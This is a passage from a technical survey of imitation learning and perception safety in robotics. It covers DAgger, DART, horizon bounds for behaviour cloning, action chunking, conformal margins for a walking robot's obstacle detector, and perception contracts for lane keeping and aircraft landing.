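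In a second experiment, the learner played Super Mario Bros., deciding five times a second which of four buttons to press. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Each round added 5,000 data points, and the score was the average distance Mario covered in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Plain behaviour cloning again stopped improving, because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck there in early rounds, but it received the expert's labels for that position and learned to get out.

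The best DAgger version averaged 3,030 units. It gave the expert control half the time in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. The version that gave the expert no control after the first round averaged 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that the second version collected too many early examples of Mario standing in one place, which occasional expert actions would have prevented. The gap is small enough that their explanation should be treated as a guess.

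The paper also applies DAgger to handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous answer to help identify the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is modest because only the previous letter, a small part of the input, depends on the program's own output, whereas in the racing game every image depends on the earlier steering.

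### Disturbing the expert

People find it tedious to label actions while the learner drives, and a half-trained robot's mistakes can be dangerous. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) left the expert in control and added random disturbances to the expert's commands. The expert then had to correct real deviations, whereas ALVINN used a formula to calculate the training steering for off-centre views.

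DART chooses the disturbances to resemble the learner's errors. It trains a first policy, measures how its commands differ from the expert's on held-out demonstrations, and gives the disturbances the same pattern of variation across the robot's controls. It then scales them to a guess at the final policy's total error. On a simulated humanoid, DART matched DAgger's final performance in a third of the computing time. During data collection, the disturbances lowered the expert's reward by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

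Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. After 40 demonstrations per method, behaviour cloning succeeded in 49% of trials and DART in 79%. With stronger noise, DART succeeded in 72%, possibly because the noise made demonstrating harder. They add that noise brings no benefit if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, an exception that matters a great deal in the later theory.

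### Long runs without a penalty

The quadratic bound was the standard argument for collecting data interactively until Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the length of the run need not matter. They analyse behaviour cloning with *log loss*, which penalises a policy by the logarithm of $1/p$ when it gave probability $p$ to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and is one of the $|\Pi|$ policies that the learner chooses between, then with probability $1-\delta$ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

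$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $R$ is the range of the total reward over a run. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 14% of $R$, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If the reward is up to 1 per step, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than $T^2$.

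The proof uses the share of runs with at least one mistake, shown in the middle column of the table above. This share is the same whether the learner or the expert drives, because both visit the same states until they first disagree, so the shift from the expert's states to the learner's does not increase it. Log loss keeps the share small. Its sum over a run is the log loss of the whole run, so training fits entire runs, and each counts as one example regardless of length. The quadratic bound still holds when only $e$ is known about the learner, but with enough recordings, log loss rules out bad cases such as the table's first row.

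DAgger's guarantee in the same setting is proportional to $uT\ln|\Pi|/n$, which is no better unless $u$ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states and two actions in which no method, even one that queries the expert, can do better than a shortfall proportional to $T/n$. DAgger can still help policies with separate parameters for each time step, but hardly anyone trains such policies. More seriously, if the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of runs needed can grow as $T^2$ again. Human drivers do not steer identically twice, so this caveat applies to most driving data.

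These conditions also explain why the result does not conflict with the kart experiment. A linear function of 1,425 colour values almost certainly cannot reproduce a person's steering, so the expert's policy was not among the candidates, and more laps could not close the gap.

### Two systems with identical recordings

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion for actions such as steering angles. It proves that a learner with a small error on the recordings can have an error in operation that grows with the number of steps, $T$, at least as fast as $1.05^T$ times the error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. This can happen even in very stable systems, where the effect of any small push dies away exponentially both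 under the expert's control and with no control at all. The result applies to every method that learns from the recordings alone and produces a "simple" policy, meaning one that is smooth, depends only on the current state, and is either deterministic or has the same random noise in every state.

The argument uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. With one choice of the free parameter in their construction, the state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and the commands $v$ and $w$ change them as follows:

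$$\text{System 1:}\quad p' = 1.2\,p + 0.3\,q + v,\qquad q' = -0.3\,p + 0.6\,q + w$$
$$\text{System 2:}\quad p' = -0.95\,p + 0.3\,q + v,\qquad q' = 0.6\,q + w$$

Without commands, both systems settle to zero. In system 1, $p$ would grow without $q$, but the link between them pulls it back. The expert for system 1 sets $v = -1.2p - 0.3q$ and the expert for system 2 sets $v = 0.95p - 0.3q$, so each brings $p$ to zero in one step. In this part of the task, every recording starts with $p = 0$, where both experts choose $v = -0.3q$ and both systems move identically.

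A learner that copies what it sees will use $v = ap - 0.3q$ with some guess for $a$, since a smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero. The $-0.3q$ term removes the link that kept $p$ from growing in system 1. Each step then multiplies $p$ by $1.2 + a$ in system 1 and by $a - 0.95$ in system 2. No value of $a$ keeps both factors between $-1$ and 1. The best compromise is $a = -0.125$, which gives 1.075 and $-1.075$. At that rate, an initial error of one millimetre in $p$ grows to about 1.4 metres after 100 steps. In the full proof, the initial error comes from another part of the task, which the learner can learn only approximately.

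Sending no command would have been safe in both systems, but it would not have imitated the expert. In simulations of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random commands did better than every learned policy they tried. They also found that as training went on, the policies performed worse in operation while their error on held-out recordings fell.

### Button presses and steering angles

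The results of 2024 and 2025 are compatible because they measure imitation error differently. Foster and colleagues count any difference from the expert as a mistake. This makes sense for Mario's buttons, because a learner can press exactly the right ones on most runs, and no error accumulates on those runs. But a steering network that outputs 10.34 degrees where the expert chose 10.37 has also made a mistake by this count, and it makes one at practically every step. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which $n$ recordings suffice to learn a continuous action to within about $1/n$, yet the expected share of exact matches is zero. The horizon-free bound still holds in that case, but it doesn't rule out that the learner loses all of the reward.

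Rounding steering angles to a fixed set of values does not remove the problem, because the rounding error can grow from step to step. The exponential result is a worst case, though. Foster and colleagues tested log loss on a simulated two-legged walker with continuous joint commands and found that error did not grow with the length of the run. The exponential result does not apply to DAgger, because DAgger asks the expert about states that the learner reaches. One label with $p$ away from zero would show the learner which way to correct.

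### Looking less often, or recording more widely

The two-system trap depends on the policy being simple, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid it. One is to alternate between the two experts' responses to $p$. The first response brings $p$ to zero in system 1. In system 2 it multiplies $p$ by $-2.15$, and the second response then brings $p$ to zero. A non-smooth policy can achieve something similar by choosing its response according to the size of $p$, so that a wrong response soon pushes $p$ into a range where the policy uses the other one. Better recordings also work. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction, plain behaviour cloning learns how to correct $p$, and its error grows only in proportion to $T$.

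*Action chunking*, which was already common in robotics, is a more practical way to avoid compounding error. The policy receives one observation, outputs several commands, and executes them all before receiving another. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this prevents compounding in systems that are stable without feedback. The learner's reactions amplify the error, and because it doesn't react during a chunk, the system's own stability has time to shrink the error. Moderately long chunks are enough to keep the error in operation within a constant factor of the error on the recordings, however long the run. The proof assumes that the learner's commands would stabilise some model of the system, though the model need not be accurate.

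In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while merely predicting further ahead had little lasting effect. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is not stable by itself, chunking made performance much worse. Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved that, for unstable systems, no method that sees only the expert's ordinary runs can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

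Zhang and colleagues therefore change the recordings in such cases, using a simpler version of DART. They add noise of a fixed size to the expert's commands in half of the runs, but record the command the expert intended. If the system and policies are smooth and the expert can stabilise the system, the squared error when the learner runs grows at most in proportion to $T$. The clean runs matter because noise shifts the average path, so a learner trained only on noisy runs may fit the wrong path. On HalfCheetah, a single batch of such data did about as well as the repeated rounds of DAgger and DART. They leave open whether repeated rounds add anything beyond a good first batch.

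A car's position in its lane is not stable without feedback. A car that points one degree to the left keeps moving left until somebody steers, so the guarantee for chunks does not cover a network that outputs steering angles. A network that outputs a path for a separate controller to follow is closer to the robot arm, whose low-level controller pulls it back to the commanded position. This comparison holds only if the controller can measure the car's distance from the path. If that distance comes from a perception module that is wrong when the car is off-centre, the controller will keep the car on the wrong line.

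## A walking robot's obstacle detector under a changed planner

A perception module that makes mistakes from unfamiliar positions does not always need retraining. If engineers know how large the mistakes can be, they can add a margin to the module's outputs so that the robot stays further from whatever it detects. But the margin changes where the robot walks, and therefore which mistakes the module makes. Dixit and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, studied this problem in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), using a four-legged robot that had to cross a room containing chairs. An extended version (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) added a second kind of detector and a faster robot.

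The robot, a Unitree Go1, carries a depth camera with a 70-degree field of view. Its perception module is 3DETR, a network that other researchers had trained to put boxes around objects in 3D scenes. The planner looks for a path across floor that no box covers. The team wanted to guarantee, without changing the network, that the robot would collide in at most 15% of new rooms.

### Choosing a margin from nine rooms

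*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a limit on its next error. It only requires that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, so that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. It makes no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

Suppose an engineer tests a detector in nine rooms and records how far its boxes would have to grow in each room to cover the chairs completely. In centimetres, the nine scores are 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 90. A tenth room from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Its score exceeds 60 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. A margin of 60 centimetres therefore covers the chairs in a new room with a probability of at least 80%. In general, with $N$ scores and a permitted failure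 rate $\epsilon$, the margin is the score in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil ,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. For a failure rate of 5%, nine rooms are too few, because the rule asks for the tenth of nine scores. The engineer would need at least 19.

The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine rooms the engineer could have drawn. If the nine rooms happened to be easy, the margin would be too small. Mei and colleagues therefore choose a higher position, so that the promised rate holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. With their 400 calibration rooms and a limit of 15%, this moves the margin from the 341st score to the 357th.

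### The margin that changes its own data

Once the larger boxes send the robot along new paths, the scores collected along its old paths are no longer valid, as in the earlier example of a recalibrated detector. The new room can no longer be ranked with the old ones, because the robot moves through it by a different rule. If the engineer records new data with the corrected detector, the margin changes again, and so does the path.

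Dixit and colleagues avoid this circle by taking the robot's path out of the score. They fix a set $S$ of sampled states (positions and velocities) that the planner may use, and score room $i$ by its worst state:

$$U_i = \max_{s \in S}\big(\text{smallest margin that covers every chair visible from } s \text{ in room } i\big).$$

If a detector needs 5 centimetres from most positions in a room but 70 from behind one armchair, the room's score is 70, whether or not the robot ever goes behind the armchair. Conformal prediction uses one such score per room. A new planner can change which positions the robot visits but not which room it is in, so the distribution of scores stays the same. The method therefore needs no allowance for a shift caused by the planner, whereas the bounds for a logged error rate had to allow for a shift in the distribution of camera frames.

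The resulting margin was 0.75 metres on each side of every box. For comparison, the team calibrated a version that limited the average error over rooms and states, which needed a margin of only 0.05 metres.

The larger margin prevents collisions only if the planner stays on floor that the map shows as free and never enters a state from which a collision is unavoidable. The calibration does not account for chairs hidden from view, so the planner must also treat unseen floor as possibly occupied.

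### Recovering floor from several views

A chair half a metre wide becomes an obstacle two metres wide when each side grows by 0.75 metres, and a few of these can block an 8-metre room. The team recovers much of the lost floor with a filter that keeps a point marked as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied:

$$\text{occupied}_{t+1} = \text{occupied}_t \cap \text{new estimate}_{t+1}.$$

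Suppose the first view places the chair 40 centimetres too far left and a later view places it 40 centimetres too far right. Measured from the chair's true centre, the first enlarged box runs from −1.4 to 0.6 metres and the second from −0.6 to 1.4. Their overlap is only 1.2 metres wide but still contains the whole chair.

The filter depends on worst-case calibration. If every enlarged box contains the whole chair, their overlap does too. But if the box from even one view leaves out part of the chair, the filter marks that part as free floor, and no later view can restore it.

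### A hundred simulated rooms and thirty real layouts

In simulation, each room was 8 metres square with one to five chairs, and the goal was about 7 metres away. Mei and colleagues report no collisions in 100 new rooms with the worst-case margin. In one comparison, the robot with this margin reached the goal in 90% of rooms, and the map wrongly showed part of a chair as free floor in 7%. When the boxes were enlarged according to the network's confidence instead, the robot reached the goal in 97% of rooms, but the map had such errors in 67% and the robot collided in 3%.

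The team could also use some of the rooms to improve the detector before calibrating it. Using 200 rooms for each purpose reduced the margin to 0.64 metres, and the robot reached the goal in 94% of rooms. Using 300 for training and only 100 for calibration raised the margin to 0.93 metres and cut the success rate to 76%. With so few calibration rooms, the rule has to use a score closer to the worst one.

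For the physical trials, the team set up 30 layouts of four to eight chairs, none of which had appeared in training or calibration, and ran each method once per layout. With the 0.73-metre margin obtained from simulation, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of the layouts. With the averaged method's 0.02-metre margin, it hit a chair in half of the layouts, and its map had errors in all of them.

The team later raised the robot's average speed from 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second. They reused the calibration by keeping the sampled positions and increasing only the speeds. The faster robot collided in three of 15 new layouts (20%), compared with 67% for the averaged method. That is above the 15% limit, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would collide in three or more of 15 runs about 40% of the time.

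### More misdetections with fewer collisions

Changing the planner's weights directly tests for closed-loop shift. When the robot cannot yet see a route to the goal, it walks to an intermediate point at the edge of the known free floor. The planner chooses this point by adding the cost of reaching it to the distance that would remain. Mei and colleagues multiplied the weight on the remaining distance by ten and changed nothing else.

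They measured the shift as the KL divergence between the distribution of states the robot visited and the distribution of states used for calibration. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between each state's frequencies in the two distributions, and it is zero when the distributions match.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Divergence | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
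|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Average error | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst error in each room | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst error in each room | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

The robots moved further from the calibration distribution by similar amounts under both methods. The averaged method far exceeded the 15% misdetection limit with either weight, while the worst-case method stayed well below it.

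Mei and colleagues write that the greater shift led to more collisions for the averaged method, but their table shows collisions falling from 14% to 2%. With 100 independent rooms per setting, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the 54% and 64% misdetection rates about 15% of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as the fall in collisions much less often, so that fall needs an explanation more than the rise in misdetections does.

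This is partly because the columns count different events. A misdetection is any overlap between a chair and the floor marked as free, at any time in the run, even in a corner the robot never approaches. A collision also requires the robot to walk through that overlap. If every collision followed a misdetection, as it should with a safe planner, 14 of 54 faulty maps led to a collision under the first weight and only 2 of 64 under the second. The heavier weight favours points closer to the goal, so the robot probably took more direct routes and spent less time manoeuvring beside chairs it had partly missed, though the team did not test this.

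In another of its experiments, each room had a single chair directly between the start and the goal, and the averaged method collided in more than 15% of rooms. The 2% collision rate therefore depended on the combination of planner and furniture. An engineer who looked only at collisions would have approved the new weight, even though the map was no more reliable than before.

### What the 85 per cent covers

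The 85% guarantee refers to the share of rooms, and a failure in one room can repeat on every trip. For a robot that always works in the same flat, outcomes on different days are therefore not independent. If the flat is among the 15% where detection fails, the robot may miss the same chair every day.

The guarantee also requires new rooms to come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, so a guarantee for rooms with chairs does not extend to a warehouse with glass partitions. The calibration checks only sampled states, 2,000 in most of the simulations, and a robot walking between two of them may see a chair from an untested angle. Reducing the set to 1,050 states made the calibration easier but cut the share of goals reached from 90% to 47%, probably because the planner had fewer routes to choose from.

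The method also applies the same margin everywhere, even where the detector is accurate to a few centimetres. Perception contracts for lane keeping and landing instead let the error bound vary with the vehicle's state. In rooms with rotated chairs, the margin grew to 1.10 metres because the boxes could not rotate, and the robot often got stuck. Mei and colleagues replaced the boxes with a predicted map of occupied floor and report a 46% gain in goals reached, with collisions still within the limit.

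### When the obstacles react

This argument assumes that the obstacles stay where they are. It fails with a pedestrian, who reacts to the robot, because the robot's policy changes the contents of the room as well as the robot's view of it.

One answer is to choose a higher score from the calibration data. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) uses the result that raising the quantile by $\delta$ restores the guarantee if the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions is at most $\delta$. For a failure rate of 15% and a distance of 0.10, the margin has to cover 95% of the calibration scores instead of 85%. At a distance of 0.15 it has to cover all of them, and beyond that the rule gives no margin. The distance was at least 0.83 for the invented car that drifted out of its lane. Engineers can also reweight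 the calibration data by how much more often each case occurs under the new policy. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of calculating these weights has limited the method's practical use, particularly for high-dimensional data.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) run the vehicle, calibrate the margin, run the vehicle again with the new margin, and repeat until the margin stops changing. In simulations of two vehicles crossing paths, 43% of runs without a margin ended in a collision. One calibration on 1,000 runs eliminated collisions, but only 90.5% of runs succeeded because the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With four rounds of 250 runs each, 96.5% of runs succeeded and 0.5% ended in a collision.

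When three vehicles all used margins, the margins from a single calibration became outdated and were too small, rather than too cautious as in the other setting. The other vehicles were outside their predicted regions 40% of the time, against a permitted 10%. Four rounds of calibration reduced this to 11%, and retraining the motion predictor in each round reduced it to 7%.

The process settles if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. Binny and Dixit prove this but do not show that their simulated vehicles meet the condition. When they ran more rounds of the three-vehicle case without retraining, the margins began to move again, which suggests that the condition failed there.

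Their guarantee applies only once the margin has settled. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, seek one that holds in every round. Let $r$ be the current margin and $q$ the margin that the latest data call for. Let $\kappa$ be a bound on how far the other agents' paths can move for each metre of change in the margin. The next margin $r'$ must then satisfy

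$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r| .$$

The last term covers the reaction to the change. In a simulation with six quadcopters, the first margin was 8 metres, the data supported a margin of 1.31 metres, and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The smallest safe new margin was $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres. Reducing the margin to 1.31 metres at once would have relied on data from quadcopters that were reacting to a neighbour with an 8-metre margin. After five updates the margin had fallen to about 1 metre.

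The extra term mattered most in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who steps away from it. Without the term, the share of pedestrian paths inside the predicted region dropped almost to zero in the early rounds, against a target of 90%. With it, the share stayed on target while the margin shrank to 0.78 metres. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence on safety because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear by themselves, and every method avoided all collisions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same rule to feedback controllers. The new threshold is the old one plus a bound on the difference between two policies.

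These guarantees need a first margin that is already safe and a true upper bound on how strongly others react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can calculate the bound for a simulated pedestrian because they wrote its reactions. For real pedestrians, engineers would have to estimate it from how pedestrians behaved under policies the engineers have already run.

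## Perception contracts for lane keeping, taxiing and landing

The walking robot used one margin for every position, calibrated over all the positions its planner could choose. A bound that varies with position can be tighter where perception is more accurate. A lane detector, for example, may be accurate to 5 centimetres at the lane's centre but only to 50 at its edge. To set such a bound, engineers need to know which positions the car will reach, but those positions depend on the detector's errors, so the problem seems circular.

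A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has developed *perception contracts* to avoid this circular problem. A perception contract is a bound on perception error, for given states and environments, that is enough to prove the whole system safe.

### One step at a time

The circle disappears if engineers choose a set of states and prove two things about it:

1. Whenever the car is in the set, the perception error is within the bound.
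2. Whenever the car is in the set and the error is within the bound, the car is still in the set one step later.

If the car starts in the set, the first statement limits the error at the first step. The second statement then guarantees that the car is still in the set at the next step, where the first statement applies again. By induction over time, the car never leaves the set. A set that the system never leaves once inside is called an *invariant set*. Neither statement depends on how often each state occurs, so a shift in the state distribution inside the set cannot invalidate the proof.

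In the earlier example of two teams, perception was exact for offsets up to 0.3 metres, so the set to try is the offsets from 0 to 0.3. Inside it the perceived offset equals the true one, and the next offset is

$$x' = (1-k)\,x + 0.1 .$$

For $k$ between 0 and 1, the largest next offset comes from $x = 0.3$ and equals $0.4 - 0.3k$. This is at most 0.3 only if $k$ is at least one third. The recorded driver's $k = 0.5$ passes, since it takes the car from 0.3 metres to 0.25. The new controller's $k = 0.2$ fails, since it takes the car from 0.3 metres to 0.34. The check therefore rejects the combination that left its lane, without anyone having to run the two modules together. The teams can then raise $k$ to at least one third or make perception exact up to 0.5 metres, a larger set with which $k = 0.2$ passes.

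In this example the check rejects exactly the controllers that fail, but in other cases it can reject safe ones. If perception were wrong by only a millimetre beyond 0.3 metres, the car with $k = 0.2$ would be safe, but the check on the smaller set would still fail. A failed check only means that the engineers have to try another set or bound.

### How much error each position allows

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a function $M$ that assigns to each state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted perception outputs. The contract must meet two conditions. *Conformance* means that the real module's output lies in $M(x)$ for every state and environment in a stated range. *Correctness* means that the system stays safe no matter which output in $M(x)$ perception returns at each step.

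Their theorem requires conformance on every state the real system reaches, which they concede "may seem circular". In practice, a very rough overestimate of those states is enough, and engineers can then use the contract to prove that the system stays in a much smaller region. The same induction works if conformance covers every state the system could reach with permitted outputs. Engineers can calculate that *reachable set* from the contract, the controller and the physics, without the real perception module.

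Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate more error than a car at the edge. In the running example, suppose the invariant set is all offsets from 0 to the safety limit of 0.8 metres, with $k = 0.2$. If perception underestimates the offset by $e$, the next offset is $x - 0.2(x-e) + 0.1$, which stays within the limit as long as $e \le 3.5 - 4x$.

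| True offset (m) | Largest permitted underestimate (m) | Underestimate by the learned module (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the car is in the middle of the lane, a one-step perception error as large as the lane's width would do no harm. The faulty module breaks the contract only in the last 4 centimetres before the limit, but the closed loop steers the car into that region.

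### Working back from the safety requirement

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, build the contract from the safety requirement and use data only to centre it:

1. Divide the states into regions.
2. In each region, run the perception module on images with known true positions, and fit a linear function from the true value to the module's typical output. This allows for a consistent bias.
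3. Use the controller's program and the vehicle's equations of motion to find the nearest output to the typical one that would take the vehicle out of the invariant set.
4. Permit every output closer than that.

In region $i$, the permitted outputs form a ball whose centre depends on the true value $m^*(x)$:

$$M(x) = \{\, z : \|z - (A_i\, m^*(x) + b_i)\| \le r_i \,\}.$$

The regression gives $A_i$ and $b_i$, and the search in step 3 gives the radius $r_i$. The contract is therefore correct by construction, however bad the network is. Hsieh and colleagues confirm its correctness with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, because the code that runs on a vehicle can differ from the equations in a proof. The last step is to measure how often the real module's outputs fall inside the ball, a share they call *precision*.

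Their main test was a simulated electric car that found its lane with a network called LaneNet. The car started up to 1.2 metres from the centre and up to 15 degrees off its heading, and had to stay within 2 metres of the centre. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, reports precision above 90% in parts of the state space.

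Precision was poor in some of the safest states, with the car centred and pointing straight ahead. This is consistent with the table above because the two results use different invariants. The table's invariant only requires the car to stay in its lane. The 2021 paper describes a proof in which the car's tracking error must never grow, and if that error is zero, any mistake makes it grow. The permitted ball therefore shrinks to almost nothing in these states, even though mistakes matter least there. A contract depends on the choice of invariant as much as on the network, so a good detector can score poorly because of the invariant chosen.

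Astorga and colleagues use a program to search for the form of the contract. A decision-tree learner proposes a logical formula that covers the errors seen in the data. A checker then looks for a permitted error that would break the invariant and returns it to the learner as a counterexample. They tested the method on a lane-keeping car and on a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

Both methods take the controller as given. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) also change the controller in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*. They search a simulator for runs in which the current controller fails, fit a simple model of the perception errors in those runs, design a new controller that tolerates those errors, and search again. The data therefore come from the states that the latest controller reaches, as in DAgger. They stop when the search finds no failures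 within a fixed number of attempts, which does not prove that none remain.

### Landing an aircraft in changing light

No contract can cover every kind of weather, so engineers also have to find the conditions in which one exists. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DAREPC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts), searches for these conditions. It fits a contract to sampled data, calculates the reachable set, and returns the contract if the whole set lies inside the safety requirement. If the set lies completely outside the requirement at some moment, DAREPC returns a counterexample. If the set lies partly outside, DAREPC splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes the environments in which perception is worst, and fits a new contract.

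The first case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The state has six dimensions. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres, and the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the landing. The two environment dimensions are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

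After 12 refinements, DAREPC found a range of lighting for which the contract proves a safe landing. It had removed most very dim and very bright conditions, as expected, but also a region of nearly normal ambient light with the sun between about 14 and 23 degrees from the runway's direction, where glare hid the runway points from the network. With the sun at the same angle and much dimmer ambient light, the network worked well because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately would probably have missed both effects.

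DAREPC could not prove landing safe in low sun, but its formal counterexample came from a second, wider range of starting positions, with heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. DAREPC narrowed this range to a set of starting states and lighting conditions from which all 30 simulated landings broke the requirement. For the first range, 8 of 10 simulations failed in the lighting conditions that DAREPC had removed, so it was mostly right to remove them.

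The second case was a drone flying through a series of gates in a simulator that reconstructs a real laboratory from photographs. The state has 12 dimensions, and the environment consists of fog and light.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 6 | 12 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Measured conformance when fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Refinements of the environment | 12 | 23 |
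| Safe simulations inside the accepted range | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe simulations outside it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends perception contracts to prove that an aircraft converges to its path. The older contracts guarantee only that it stays within a set.

### Ninety per cent conformance

The theorem requires the real module to conform at every state, whereas the landing contract was only meant to achieve 90%. Nobody can prove conformance from first principles, as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge, because no formal description exists of which images belong to which true position. Li and colleagues therefore estimate it from samples. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ samples conform, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true fraction is at least

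$$\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A gap of 1% and a $\delta$ of 0.1% require about 34,500 samples, whether the state has three dimensions or twelve. The formula is strictly valid only for samples that were not used to fit the contract, but the algorithm counts the same samples it uses for fitting.

A system can also fail every time even when its perception module conforms to the contract in a high percentage of states. In the lane example, the faulty module conforms at every offset from 0 to 0.76 metres, out of a range of 0 to 0.8. If offsets are drawn evenly from that range, its conformance is 95%, higher than the landing contract's. The car still leaves its lane every time, because it cannot avoid the 5% of states where the module fails. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability of safety because the sampling distribution may not resemble the one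 in operation.

The landing results are more encouraging. In the 30 safe simulations, the contract held for 98.6% of about 30,000 observations, so each landing had about 14 violations on average. Only one flight left the calculated reachable set, and it still met the requirement. The aircraft therefore tolerated occasional violations, but the proof doesn't explain why, because it assumes there are none. Thirty successes would also be fairly likely if the failure rate were 5%, and possible if it were 10%.

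Li and colleagues state that their method makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment. This brings back the original problem for the drone, because its position estimate combines the latest image with earlier ones, so the error at a given point depends on how the drone got there. They therefore collected samples along the planned path. Another controller that flew a wider curve through the same point would produce a different history of images and perhaps a different error, but the contract would permit the same outputs because it depends only on the current position.

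Two papers from 2025 try to narrow the gap between testing perception on samples and proving how it behaves. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) bounds how an image changes with the vehicle's state, so the calculated reachable set is guaranteed to contain the true one, but only for the visual effects that the engineers have modelled. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) keeps a sampled model of perception but separately checks the resulting guarantee against data from deployment.

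### TaxiNet and the order of errors

Contracts do not account for how likely each error is. A 2023 case study by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues includes these likelihoods in its analysis of TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It replaces the camera and network with error frequencies measured on a dataset. Li and colleagues describe the model as a system that moves between a finite number of states with given probabilities. The study uses it to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, which regulators may find more useful than a proof that fails because of one rare error.

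A table of error frequencies uses the same frequency for every position within a category, such as "left of centre", although the network may be much worse at the outer end. If a new controller spends more time there, this closed-loop shift within a single cell of the table makes the measured frequency too low.

A table of error frequencies also doesn't show the order in which errors occur. Suppose the network is wrong on 10% of images and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after five wrong images in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of this happening within 1,000 images is about 1%. But if the 100 errors come from ten worn patches of paint, each visible in ten successive images, the aircraft leaves the taxiway every time, even though the error frequency is the same. A contract handles the second case correctly because it allows for the worst permitted output at every step. For the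 same reason, it may reject a network whose large errors are rare and scattered.

### Distance from the training data as a bound

Dean and colleagues, whose simulated vehicle stayed near its training data, derived their guarantee from a different kind of bound. They assume that perception error grows at a limited rate as the vehicle moves away from a training example. Let $e$ be the largest perception error during a drive and $d$ the largest distance from the training data. Then

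$$e \le R_0 + S\,d \qquad\text{and}\qquad d \le d_0 + \Phi\, e .$$

$R_0$ is the error on the training data and $S$ the rate at which error grows with distance. $d_0$ is how far from the data the vehicle would go with perfect perception, and $\Phi$ is how far the controller lets each metre of perception error move it. Each inequality contains the other's unknown, which is the circle again in two lines. Substituting one into the other gives

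$$e \le \frac{R_0 + S\,d_0}{1 - S\,\Phi},$$

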